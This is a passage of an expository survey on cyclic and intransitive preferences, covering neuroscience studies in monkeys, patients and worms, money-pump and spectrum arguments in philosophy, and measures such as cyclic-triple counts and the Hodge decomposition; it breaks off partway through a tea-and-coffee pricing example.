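The neurons' responses do depend on the range of amounts on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes neurons whose firing rate rises roughly in a straight line with an offer's value, but less steeply when the range is wider. Five drops of a juice produce a neuron's full response when five is the most the monkey can get, but only half of that response when the maximum is ten.

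This could make a monkey's choices intransitive if it simply preferred whichever offer produced the stronger response. Suppose it chooses between one drop of A, two drops of B and three drops of C, and that the maximum for each juice varies between sessions:

| Session | Maximum amounts | Responses, as a share of the maximum | Preferred offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 2, B 5 | A 1/2, B 2/5 | A |
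| B against C | B 5, C 10 | B 2/5, C 3/10 | B |
| C against A | C 5, A 4 | C 3/5, A 1/4 | C |

The monkey's preferences would form a cycle because the exchange rates between the juices changed with their ranges. To test whether exchange rates do change this way, Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions. If the monkeys had compared the uncorrected responses, the exchange rate would have changed by a factor of two. The ratio of the exchange rates in the two halves of a session averaged 1.006, so the rate barely changed.

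Some later stage in the decision must therefore correct for the range. The researchers suggest that the brain does this by adjusting the strength of the connections from these neurons. Adaptation is still useful because a neuron that uses its whole range of firing rates can represent a given difference in value more clearly despite noise. Rustichini and colleagues proved that when responses are linear, adapting fully to the range maximizes the animal's expected reward. Selective integration can also make noisy choices more accurate, but it causes cycles, which range adaptation can avoid.

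Curved responses would have earned the monkeys a little more juice than the linear ones did, but Rustichini and colleagues suggest that linear responses may make it easier to choose transitively.

### Choosing with a damaged brain

If the brain needs a particular area to keep its values in order, damage to that area should cause cyclic preferences. Several studies found that people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobe (the ventromedial frontal lobe) made more cyclic choices than healthy people. But those studies couldn't distinguish cyclic preferences from choices that were only less consistent.

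Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to distinguish the two explanations. Patients and healthy people chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. In each category, they chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and the researchers tested whether their choices violated the triangle inequality. Participants also chose once between each pair in a larger set, and the researchers counted the cyclic choices in this set, as earlier studies had. They counted a choice as cyclic if the person picked an item over one that ranked higher in their choices overall.

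| Group | People | Significant violations of the triangle inequality | Cyclic choices in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial frontal damage | 13 | 0 of 39 tests | 9.93% |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 1 of 30 tests | 9.09% |
| Healthy | 20 | 5 of 60 tests | 5.71% |

The patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclic choices than the healthy group, but none significantly violated the triangle inequality. Yu and colleagues concluded that the patients' preferences were transitive but unstable.

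Response times supported this. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold and the person chooses it. The three groups differed only in the size of the fluctuations, which were largest in the patients with ventromedial damage. When these patients chose against their own ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people. The model predicts this difference because larger fluctuations bring the evidence for the lower-ranked option to the threshold sooner.

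The triangle inequality is a weak test for people whose choices are this noisy, however. Suppose a patient truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer with probability e. Then

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) = (1 − e) + (1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e,

which is more than 1 only if e is less than 1/3. A patient who made mistakes more than a third of the time would pass the test despite having a cycle. One patient who made many cyclic choices chose the higher-ranked artwork between 53 and 73 per cent of the time in every pair, so the test could hardly have detected a cycle in that patient's choices. The study is good evidence that ventromedial damage makes preferences less stable, and it makes consistent new cycles unlikely, but it can't rule out weaker ones.

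Four of the healthy group's five violations involved gambles, one involved chocolate, and none involved artworks. This suggests that true cycles are less common among ordinary goods than among gambles, although the numbers are small.

Yu and colleagues think that several areas contribute to valuing options, so others can compensate when one is damaged. The hippocampus, better known for its role in memory, may be one of these areas. Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, compared 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage, 30 epilepsy patients with damage outside the temporal lobe, and 30 healthy people. When choosing between candy bars, the patients with hippocampal damage were intransitive 6.07 per cent of the time, compared with 3.37 per cent for the other patients and 2.75 per cent for the healthy group. In the 16 hippocampal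 patients for whom the researchers had scans, the extent of the damage and the rate of intransitive choices had a correlation of 0.68.

A person may judge how much she would enjoy a candy bar partly by remembering eating one. If her memories are harder to retrieve, her estimate may change each time. Enkavi and colleagues therefore treated the intransitive choices as a sign of noise and did not test for true cycles. The patients' rate of intransitive choices matched that of a simulated person whose valuations were about 30 per cent random error.

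Carelessness is a poor explanation for the intransitive choices of patients with hippocampal damage, since they took longer to choose than the other participants, and intransitive choices tended to be slower in every group. But the patients may have had trouble with difficult decisions of any kind. As a control, the researchers had everyone pick the larger of two numbers, and every group chose intransitively 1 per cent of the time or less. That task was much easier than choosing between candy bars, so it can't rule out a general problem with difficult decisions.

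### Noise in the value signal

Healthy brains have noisy values too. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people while each made 108 choices. For each choice, the person picked a point on a line, where every point was a lottery with an equal chance of paying X tokens or Y tokens. Points with a larger X had a smaller Y, and the rate at which one was traded for the other varied between trials.

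These choices can reveal inconsistencies without repeated questions. Suppose someone picks lottery A when lottery B is available. If on another trial she picks B when she could have had a lottery that offers more than A in both accounts, her choices contradict each other. Longer chains of choices can be inconsistent in the same way. No participant was perfectly consistent, but the median participant had 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random.

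Most measures of inconsistency give each person a single score. To compare individual choices, Kurtz-David and colleagues left out one trial at a time and calculated how much this reduced the person's overall inconsistency. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal, anterior cingulate and posterior cingulate cortex was higher during more inconsistent choices. Activity in the same areas also rose with the value of the lottery the person chose.

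Noise can explain why areas involved in valuing options are more active during worse choices. Suppose one option is worth 4 to Maria on average and another is worth 2, but her brain's estimates fluctuate. She picks the worse option only when its estimate rises above the better one's. If the fluctuations include occasional large jumps upwards, as the researchers assume based on recordings of neurons, her value signal will tend to be unusually high when she makes this mistake. A larger true gap between the options requires a larger jump.

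The researchers checked several other explanations. People who were less precise at moving the cursor to a target, or at finding a given pair of numbers on the line, were not significantly more inconsistent in their choices. The result also held after the researchers controlled for how hard each choice was. But the scans show only a correlation, and fluctuations in attention could produce the same changes in value as noisy neurons.

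On this account, noise alone can make a person's choices intransitive, as in a random preference model. But the experiment doesn't show that true cycles arise this way, because its measure counts direct contradictions between two choices as well as longer cycles. Also, people who follow a cyclic rule would repeat the same cycle.

### A cycle in a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so researchers can study in detail how its preferences arise. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments in which 100 to 200 worms started in the middle of a dish and moved towards one of two chemicals. At certain concentrations, most worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

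This could have been Condorcet's paradox, with different worms holding different transitive rankings. To check, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. If those worms' rankings were stable, they should have chosen trimethylthiazole again, but most went to diacetyl.

The researchers then tested how each chemical affected the worms' response to the others. When they spread diacetyl throughout the dish, worms that would normally approach trimethylthiazole moved away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the background did not reduce the worms' attraction to diacetyl. This asymmetry helps explain the cycle, because trimethylthiazole becomes less attractive when the alternative is diacetyl. The researchers also found a milder asymmetry between trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole when given both, even though it attracted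 fewer worms when each chemical was tested alone.

Much of the effect comes from a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. AWA drives the worm toward trimethylthiazole, while other neurons weakly drive it away. Diacetyl reduces AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, so the drive away becomes the stronger one. Mutant worms without AWA's diacetyl receptor kept approaching trimethylthiazole even with diacetyl in the background, which is strong evidence that diacetyl acts through this receptor.

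However, full cycles were rare, appearing in only 3 per cent of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence. In more than 85 per cent of pairs, the worms preferred the chemical that was more attractive on its own. Violations of transitivity, including milder ones, were more common when all three chemicals were smells than when the set included a taste. Smells often act on the same sensory neurons, so one smell has more opportunity to change the response to another. Mammalian brains are organized very differently, but the same kind of asymmetry could cause cycles wherever options share neurons.

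## Is it a mistake to have cyclic preferences?

A worm doesn't reason, so its cyclic preferences among three smells can't be a mistake in reasoning. But people can examine and change their preferences, so it makes sense to ask whether someone who finds a cycle in hers should remove it. Decision theorists usually say she should, and their main argument is the money pump.

### The dean's three contracts

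The money pump goes back to an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tells a version of it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It is 1955, and Maria has an offer of a full professorship. The dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
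| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Maria prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the first offers a higher rank for only a little less pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 to swap it for C. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. Maria now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is offering her C again.

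Each swap gave her something she preferred, even after paying the $20. But she could have kept A without paying, and only her own preferences led her to pay, so the conclusion of the argument is that those preferences are irrational.

The obvious reply is that Maria can see where the trades lead. Suppose she knows about all three offers in advance and works backwards from the last. If she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She ends up with a contract she prefers to the one she had, and has not been exploited.

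The dean could still pump money out of her by hiding the later offers, but anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. The argument shows that her preferences are at fault only if the pump works on someone who knows everything that is coming.

### A pump that works on people who look ahead

Wlodek Rabinowicz described such a pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The trader makes three offers, repeating any that Maria refuses. For simplicity, suppose that the swap from B back to A costs $20 and the others are free. In the last round, she accepts whatever he offers, because she always prefers it to what she holds. Working backwards from there, she finds that she would end up with B if she refused the first offer, and with A and $20 less if she accepted it. She prefers the second outcome, so she makes all three trades and pays the $20.

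This calculation has a weak point, because it depends on Maria predicting what she would do after refusing the first offer. Refusing would be irrational according to the same calculation, and having made one irrational choice, she would have less reason to trust herself to choose rationally later. If she expects to make more irrational choices, refusing may look better.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Maria holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

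1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she reached the third offer, she would take C, which she prefers to A. Her real choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first offer is then between B and A with $20 less. She prefers A with $20 less, so she pays the dean for a contract she already had.

Maria never has to predict how she would behave after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still be choosing rationally at the second. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would reach the third and take C, even though she prefers B and could have had it. So refusing the second offer would be irrational, and she would take B. But she prefers getting A for $20 to getting B, so refusing the first offer can't have been rational.

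The same design works for a cycle of any length. If a difference of one cent never reverses her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than a million dollars at the first step.

### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson sets out the principles that his argument needs. In plain terms, the main ones are:

- If Maria prefers one option to another, she would give up at least some small amount to get it.
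- What she ought to choose depends only on the options she can still reach, and not on offers she has already refused.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for nothing.
- If her preferences would force her to do something irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Someone who denies the second principle could defend Maria by having her resolve at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to that plan, so that she keeps A without paying anything. But to carry out the plan, she must turn down C at the last step, even though she prefers it to A and no further offers are coming. Gustafsson thinks this kind of resolve faces problems once its defenders explain how it works.

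The fourth principle answers people who say that they will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks that whether a person is rational can't depend on whom she happens to deal with, so one possible dean is enough for his argument, whether or not cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. A critic can accept that Maria would act foolishly in the dean's office and still deny that this shows anything about her choice of lunch.

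Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that a rational person would notice what was going on and refuse to trade, but the pump with the $20 offer at the start works even on people who notice. He also points out that intransitive indifference is just as easy to exploit, although philosophers are much more willing to accept it. The drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar would swap each cup for the next and then pay to get the first one back. Gustafsson accepts this and argues that rationality requires both preference and indifference to be transitive. He also notes that people can tell similar cups apart indirectly, when one tastes different from a third cup and the other doesn't.

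Baumann's more serious objection is that the argument rests on an undefended assumption that Maria could have had better preferences. If she has good reasons for each of her three preferences, the money pump shows at most that a blameless person can get stuck. So the argument depends on whether anyone ever has good reasons for a whole cycle.

### Runners and pies

Some cyclic choices are clearly not mistakes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), discuss three runners who race two at a time. A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A gambler who gets a fixed prize for naming the winner should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. Her choices form a cycle only because the runners' results do.

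She is also safe from the money pump. Suppose she has backed A against B, and someone offers to move her bet to C for a small fee, since C usually beats A. She refuses, because C isn't running. If he also offers to replace B with C in the race, her chance of winning would rise from 55 to 65 per cent, which may be worth the fee. But she won't pay again, because no other race gives her better odds. She can rank the races by her odds, though she can't rank the runners. Because of the cycle, whoever schedules the races can still arrange them to favour one runner.

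The statistician Colin Blyth applied this reasoning to pies. If apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple, he asked, why shouldn't a diner's preferences be cyclic too? Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that she may maximize her chance of picking the tastier pie if that is what she wants, but they doubt that anyone wants it. Most people would rather eat a delicious pie that is second best on the tray than a horrible one that is the best on its tray.

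Butler and Blavatskyy answer a series of philosophical and economic arguments against cycles in choices between risky options in general, and conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. If someone always picks the option more likely to win, whether her choices are justified depends on her reasons. The broker whose reward depends on beating a rival is in the gambler's position, while a person who keeps her winnings is usually in the diner's.

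### Fred's lunch

Baumann's own example involves no contests or chance. Fred is on his way to buy a slice of pizza for $2 when he remembers he could have spaghetti for $4. The extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he decides on spaghetti. Then he thinks of saltimbocca for $6 and switches again for the same reason. But he doesn't like saltimbocca enough to pay $4 more for it than for pizza, so he goes back to pizza.

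Baumann assigns numbers to Fred's preferences. Each step up in food counts 0.3 in favour of the better meal, and the extra $2 counts only 0.001 against it. Between pizza and saltimbocca, the difference in food counts 0.6, but the extra $4 counts 0.799. This is an additive-difference model with a curved function for money, and by Tversky's theorem, such a model can produce cycles.

Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because neither cause of his cycle is a mistake. Fred cares about two things, and his concern about money doesn't grow in proportion to the amount. Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Only a failure of reason explains Kurt's cycle. On this view, rationality requires transitivity when a person cares about only one attribute, or when their concern about every attribute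 grows in proportion to its amount. Otherwise cycles are permissible, as long as they don't rank something bad above something good. Fred doesn't have to keep switching forever, since he can pick one of the three lunches.

Baumann argues that Fred can't work out how much each lunch is worth to him before comparing them. To want something is to prefer it to something else, so no lunch has a worth of its own. But a utility scale built from gambles puts the lunches in a transitive order without giving any of them an absolute worth, since it has no natural zero. For Fred's preferences to be cyclic, his view of the pizza has to change with what he compares it to, and the lack of an absolute scale doesn't show that it should.

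Cycles also conflict with another principle of choice. Suppose Fred must pick one of two raffle tickets, and the three draws are equally likely:

| Ticket | First draw | Second draw | Third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti | Pizza |
| 2 | Spaghetti | Pizza | Saltimbocca |

Whatever the draw, ticket 1 gives him a lunch he prefers to the one he would get from ticket 2. But both tickets offer the same three lunches with the same chances. Baumann accepts that preferring ticket 1 is implausible, and says that anyone who allows cycles must modify the principle that one should choose the option that is better in every case.

 

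Fred's attitude to money is also hard to defend. The $4 he refuses to spend on a saltimbocca is the same $4 he was willing to spend in two steps, and it would buy the same things either way. If he minds losing $4, he gave at least one of the $2 steps too little weight.

### From torture to a hangnail

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue against transitivity with much longer series, known as spectrum arguments. A typical one concerns pain:

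1. For any pain in the series, a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer is worse.
2. A series of such steps leads from three days of severe torture to a hangnail that lasts for a very long time.
3. If one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
4. Therefore, the hangnail is worse than the torture.
5. But the hangnail is not worse than the torture.

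The fourth and fifth statements contradict each other, so at least one of the premises must be false. Temkin and Rachels reject the third, transitivity.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2005), Voorhoeve and Binmore defend transitivity against a close relative of this argument, Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. Alice wears a device that gives her a continuous electric current, controlled by a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each turn seems worth it, but at notch 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give all the money back to return to 0.

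In Quinn's version, Alice can't feel any difference between neighbouring notches. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that this can't be true of the whole series. If every notch felt exactly like the one before, notch 1,000 would feel like notch 0. Some turns must at least change how likely she is to feel a given level of pain, even if she can't detect the change when she compares two notches on their own.

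In Erik Carlson's version of the puzzle, a turn may hurt slightly more, but $10,000 always outweighs the difference. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that Alice is using a shortcut here. She sees that the two pains are similar, ignores them, and decides by the money, much as Tversky's students ignored small differences in the chance of winning. The shortcut saves effort and usually does little harm, but in a series like this one it leaves out any extra pain again and again.

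They suggest that Alice instead compare distant notches with notch 0, and ask how much money would make staying at 0 as good as moving. Suppose she would need $60,000 to give up a move to notch 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid a move to notch 749. Then notch 11 is better than notch 749. Every notch gets a price, so the resulting order is transitive. She can test this order by choosing directly between notches that are far apart, or by repeating the exercise from a different starting notch.

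The same diagnosis fits the series of pains. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people judge them by how long they last, and so the first premise seems true at every step even if it is false at some.

But it doesn't prove that the premise is false. Someone who measured the badness of a pain by multiplying its intensity by its duration would accept every instance of the first premise, provided duration grew faster than intensity fell. Her ranking would be transitive, and she would conclude that the hangnail is worse. The fifth premise is also open to doubt. With 100 pains, each lasting twice as long as the one before, the hangnail would last about 5 × 10²⁷ years, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a pain that long. A defender of transitivity can therefore reject either premise, but needs a reason for the choice besides avoiding the cycle.

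### Several values and no single score

Temkin traces the appeal of transitivity to the idea that how good something is depends only on its own features, not on what it is compared with. But if the factors that matter vary with the comparison, as he thinks they do in spectrum cases, "better than" need not be transitive.

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that fixed values are not enough to guarantee transitivity. Suppose that three people, Alan, Betty and Chico, rank three snacks as Condorcet's voters do, and that an outcome's value is a list of how good it is for each of them. Giving everyone apples might be worth (10, 0, 1), whatever it is compared with. But if one outcome is better than another whenever it is better for most of the three, the outcomes form a cycle. Muñoz argues that transitivity is guaranteed if values don't vary with the comparison and can also be placed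 on a single line, as they can if one adds up the numbers in each list.

Muñoz uses majority rule among values only as an illustration. He considers it implausible as an account of what is better because it ignores how much is at stake. Even if apples mattered a million times more to Alan than the other snacks matter to anyone, the count would stay the same.

The rule can still be tempting. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine two options ranked on twelve equally important attributes that can't be traded against one another. If one option is ahead on eleven of them, it is hard not to call it better. But even this demanding rule can produce a cycle of twelve options, with each ahead of the next on eleven attributes and the last ahead of the first on eleven.

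Other rules come closer to what people believe. Temkin once considered buying a fireplace, with a basic model at $800 and a better one at $1,100. He preferred the basic model to none because it was worth more than $800 to him, and the better model to the basic one because the extra comfort was worth more than the extra $300. But he preferred none to the better model because $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz explains these preferences with two fixed values, comfort and cost. If two options differ greatly in cost, that difference decides between them. If they don't, comfort can decide.

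He gives a moral example as well. Some people think that morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people. On one version of this view, an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Consider three outcomes, where a dash means that the person never exists:

| Outcome | Alan | Betty | Chico |
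|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | – |
| C | – | 5 | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and A is better for him. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and B is better for her. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and C is better for him. The principle therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

A critic could say that a cyclic ranking can't be about what is *better*. The philosopher John Broome holds that being better means having more goodness, so "better than" is as transitive as any other comparative. Baumann replies that even if this is true of what is objectively better, it doesn't settle what people can rationally prefer, since a rational person can prefer the worse of two things without knowing it is worse.

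### Describing the options more finely

An apparent cycle sometimes disappears when one describes the options properly. Suppose Maria would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would make her a coward. Staying at home is then two options, one cowardly and one not. She ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last, which is a transitive order.

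Broome pointed out that this method can remove any cycle. If the description of each option includes the alternative, Fred's pizza-instead-of-spaghetti and his pizza-instead-of-saltimbocca are different options. His three preferences then concern six different options, so no option appears in more than one of them. Baumann observes that this removes the cycle, but also means that nobody's preferences among the three lunches could be transitive in any useful sense. The same method would let Maria refuse the dean's first offer, because she could say that she prefers B to paying for A when she could have kept A for nothing.

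To keep transitivity from becoming empty, Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule. Since a person can reasonably care about being a coward, Maria's two ways of staying at home are different options. But if the pizza's taste and cost are the same whichever meal Fred turned down, he has no reason to distinguish the two pizzas, and his cycle remains. Gustafsson also argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept A, so Maria cannot escape the dean.

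Under this limit, nobody can tell whether a person violates transitivity without first deciding what is worth caring about. Regret is a hard case. If it is reasonable to mind missing a larger prize, winning $3 and just missing $5 is a different outcome from winning $3 when the alternative was $1, and someone who anticipates regret may not have cyclic preferences. Otherwise, she does. Bar-Hillel and Margalit don't call such feelings irrational, but they suggest that a person who trained herself to be less swayed by regret might get better tangible results.

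### Which cycles are errors?

The two sides agree about many cases. Both count Kurt's cycle as an error, along with any cycle that comes from a slip. Neither objects to the gambler who backs different runners in different races, or to Maria's plans for her holiday, because the gambler and Maria each have a transitive order once we describe what they are choosing between.

They disagree about stable cycles that come from trading one attribute against another, such as those of Fred, Alice and Maria in the dean's office. Gustafsson thinks all of these cycles are errors, whether or not anyone ever exploits them. Baumann would excuse Fred and Maria, who care about two things and give large differences disproportionate weight. Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice's preferences are mistaken but that her shortcut can be sensible elsewhere. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such shortcuts to rounding in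 arithmetic, which is worth doing when the effort it saves matters more than the occasional wrong answer.

The case for calling a cycle an error is strongest when the person has overlooked something she cares about. One of Tversky's students who repeatedly ignores small differences in the chance of winning ends up accepting a total reduction that he would refuse in a single step. Someone who believes that morality is only about making existing people happy hasn't overlooked anything. She can compare all three outcomes together, knowing every number, and still rank them in a circle. She would have to change her moral view to remove the cycle.

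## How far from transitive is a set of choices?

Few people's choices are perfectly transitive or thoroughly cyclic, so it is useful to measure how far a person's choices are from transitive. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different answers about which of two people is further away.

*Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reports a brain-imaging experiment based on Tversky's gambles, and one participant's choices make a good test case. Gamble A had the largest prize, and gamble E had the best chance of winning.

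| Neighbouring gambles | Choice rate | Gambles two steps apart | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | A over C | 5% |
| B over C | 80% | B over D | 11% |
| C over D | 90% | C over E | 25% |
| D over E | 85% | | |

Like the other intransitive participants, this one usually took the larger prize only when the gambles were neighbours.

### Counting cyclic triples

The simplest measure counts the sets of three gambles that form a cycle. It uses only which gamble in each pair the participant chose more often, not the percentages. Here A, B and C form one cycle, B, C and D form another, and C, D and E form a third.

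Longer cycles don't need a separate count because each contains a cyclic triple, as *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose Maria prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If she prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If she prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a formula for the count in 1940. If there are n options, and option i beats wᵢ of the others, the number of cyclic triples is

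d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triples. Exactly one option beats both others in a transitive triple, but none does in a cyclic one. An option with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so the sum is the number of transitive triples. Suppose the participant also preferred D and E to A, and E to B, continuing the pattern. Gambles A to E then have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 wins, so d = 10 − (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 3.

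Kendall and Babington Smith turned the number of cyclic triples, d, into a consistency coefficient, 1 − d/d_max, which ranges from 0 to 1. Here d_max is the largest possible number of cyclic triples, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. With five gambles, d_max is 5, so the participant's three cyclic triples give a score of 0.4.

Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. With five gambles, they would average 2.5 cyclic triples and get three or more just over half the time. The number of cyclic triples can't distinguish stable cycles from noise. By this measure, the participant is no more consistent than someone tossing a coin, even though someone tossing a coin would almost never choose A over B 20 times out of 20.

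The share of cyclic triples also depends on how similar the options are. Pfefferle and colleagues showed people every pair from a set of seven pictures and asked which picture gave them more positive feelings. When the pictures ranged from very pleasant to very unpleasant, 2.8 per cent of triples were cyclic in one group of participants and none in another. With a set of more similar pictures, 4.4 per cent were cyclic. Mice had no cycles when choosing between drinks as different as almond milk and quinine, but 32 per cent of their triples were cyclic when the drinks were water and weak solutions of sugar, salt and acid. It is therefore hard to call a person or a mouse "approximately transitive" without specifying the options.

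Ties cause a further problem (Kułakowski, 2017, *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*). Suppose Maria prefers A to B and C to D, and is indifferent between every other pair. All four triples then violate transitivity, because each contains one strict preference and two ties. Without ties, at most two of the four could violate it, so the original formula no longer works. An index that counts these violations would treat the coffee drinker as inconsistent, even though her preferences contain no cycle.

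### Counting reversals

A single slip can produce many cyclic triples. Suppose someone ranks five gambles A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, except that she prefers E to A. A and E then form a cyclic triple with each of B, C and D, so she has three cyclic triples, as many as the participant.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith counted triples only because it was simple and convenient. His own measure is the smallest number of preferences that someone would have to reverse to make the whole set transitive. This number is 1 for the person with one slip and 2 for the participant. One reversal is not enough for the participant because no single preference belongs to all three cycles, but reversing the preferences for B over C and C over D produces the order D, E, C, A, B.

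Which of two people is further from transitivity can even depend on whether we count cyclic triples or reversals. Suppose Maria ranks six dishes consistently, except that she prefers the dish she ranks last to the one she ranks first. She has four cyclic triples but needs only one reversal. Tom has one cycle among his three favourite dishes and another among the other three, so he has only two cyclic triples but needs two reversals.

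Reversing a preference that someone expresses 55 per cent of the time is a smaller change than reversing one she expresses every time. The imaging study's index therefore measures the size of the changes needed to make a person's choices transitive, as a share of the largest that could be needed. Participants scored between 0 and 0.7. The researchers classed anyone above 0.3 as intransitive, because fewer than 5 per cent of 25,000 simulated people who had transitive preferences but made occasional errors scored that high.

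### Separating scores from cycles

Another approach is to ask how much of a person's preferences could come from a single set of scores. If the strength of each preference were the difference between two scores, the strengths around a circle would add up to zero:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

If they add up to anything else, scores can't fully explain them.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use this idea to split preferences into a part that fits scores and a cyclic part. This is the Hodge decomposition, which comes from geometry. Let the strength of a preference be the margin by which its choice rate exceeds one half. For the participant, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.3, and C beats A by 0.45. These margins add up to 1.25. Dividing this equally among the three comparisons gives a cyclic part of about 0.417 in each,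 and leaves

0.083, −0.117 and 0.033.

These remainders add up to zero, so they are consistent with scores of 0.05 for C, 0.017 for A and −0.067 for B. No other scores fit the original margins with a smaller sum of squared errors.

The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the whole. The cyclic part contributes 0.5208 and the scores contribute 0.0217, for a total of 0.5425. The cyclic part therefore accounts for about 96 per cent of the participant's preferences among these three gambles. The other 4 per cent comes from the scores, which rank the gambles C, A, B. Jiang and colleagues argue that anyone who derives a ranking from comparisons should also report the size of the cyclic part, so that others can judge how far to trust the ranking.

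A high cyclic share doesn't mean that a person has strong cyclic preferences, however. Compare the participant with two imaginary people who also choose 20 times between each pair:

| | Participant | Nearly indifferent person | Person with a firm ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| B over C | 80% | 55% | 100% |
| C over A | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Cyclic triples | 1 | 1 | 0 |
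| Fewest choices to change, out of 60 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Cyclic share | 96% | 100% | 11% |

The nearly indifferent person has the highest cyclic share, but changing two choices would remove her cycle. The participant would have to change seven choices, by choosing B over C nine times instead of 16. The person with a firm ranking has a cyclic share of 11 per cent even though her choices are transitive. If her margins came from scores, A would have to beat C by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but no margin can exceed 0.5.

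The share also depends on the scale. Jiang and colleagues list the logarithm of the odds as one alternative. This suits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and derives the chance of winning a comparison from the difference in scores. A choice rate of 100 per cent has infinite odds, so it needs an adjustment. If we count A's 20 wins over B as 19.5, the participant's cyclic share falls from 96 to 89 per cent.

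With more options, the decomposition can help show where a ranking is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer any of the second three to any of the first three. The overall ranking is reliable between the two sets of foods but not within them. When some pairs haven't been compared, the method can also find cycles that a count of cyclic triples would miss. For example, six options can form a cycle that contains no cyclic triple if nobody has compared the pairs that would complete one.

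### Measuring inconsistency in money

Shoppers rarely choose repeatedly between the same two things, so economists often measure inconsistency from prices and purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which could be tea and coffee:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Maria buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
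|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
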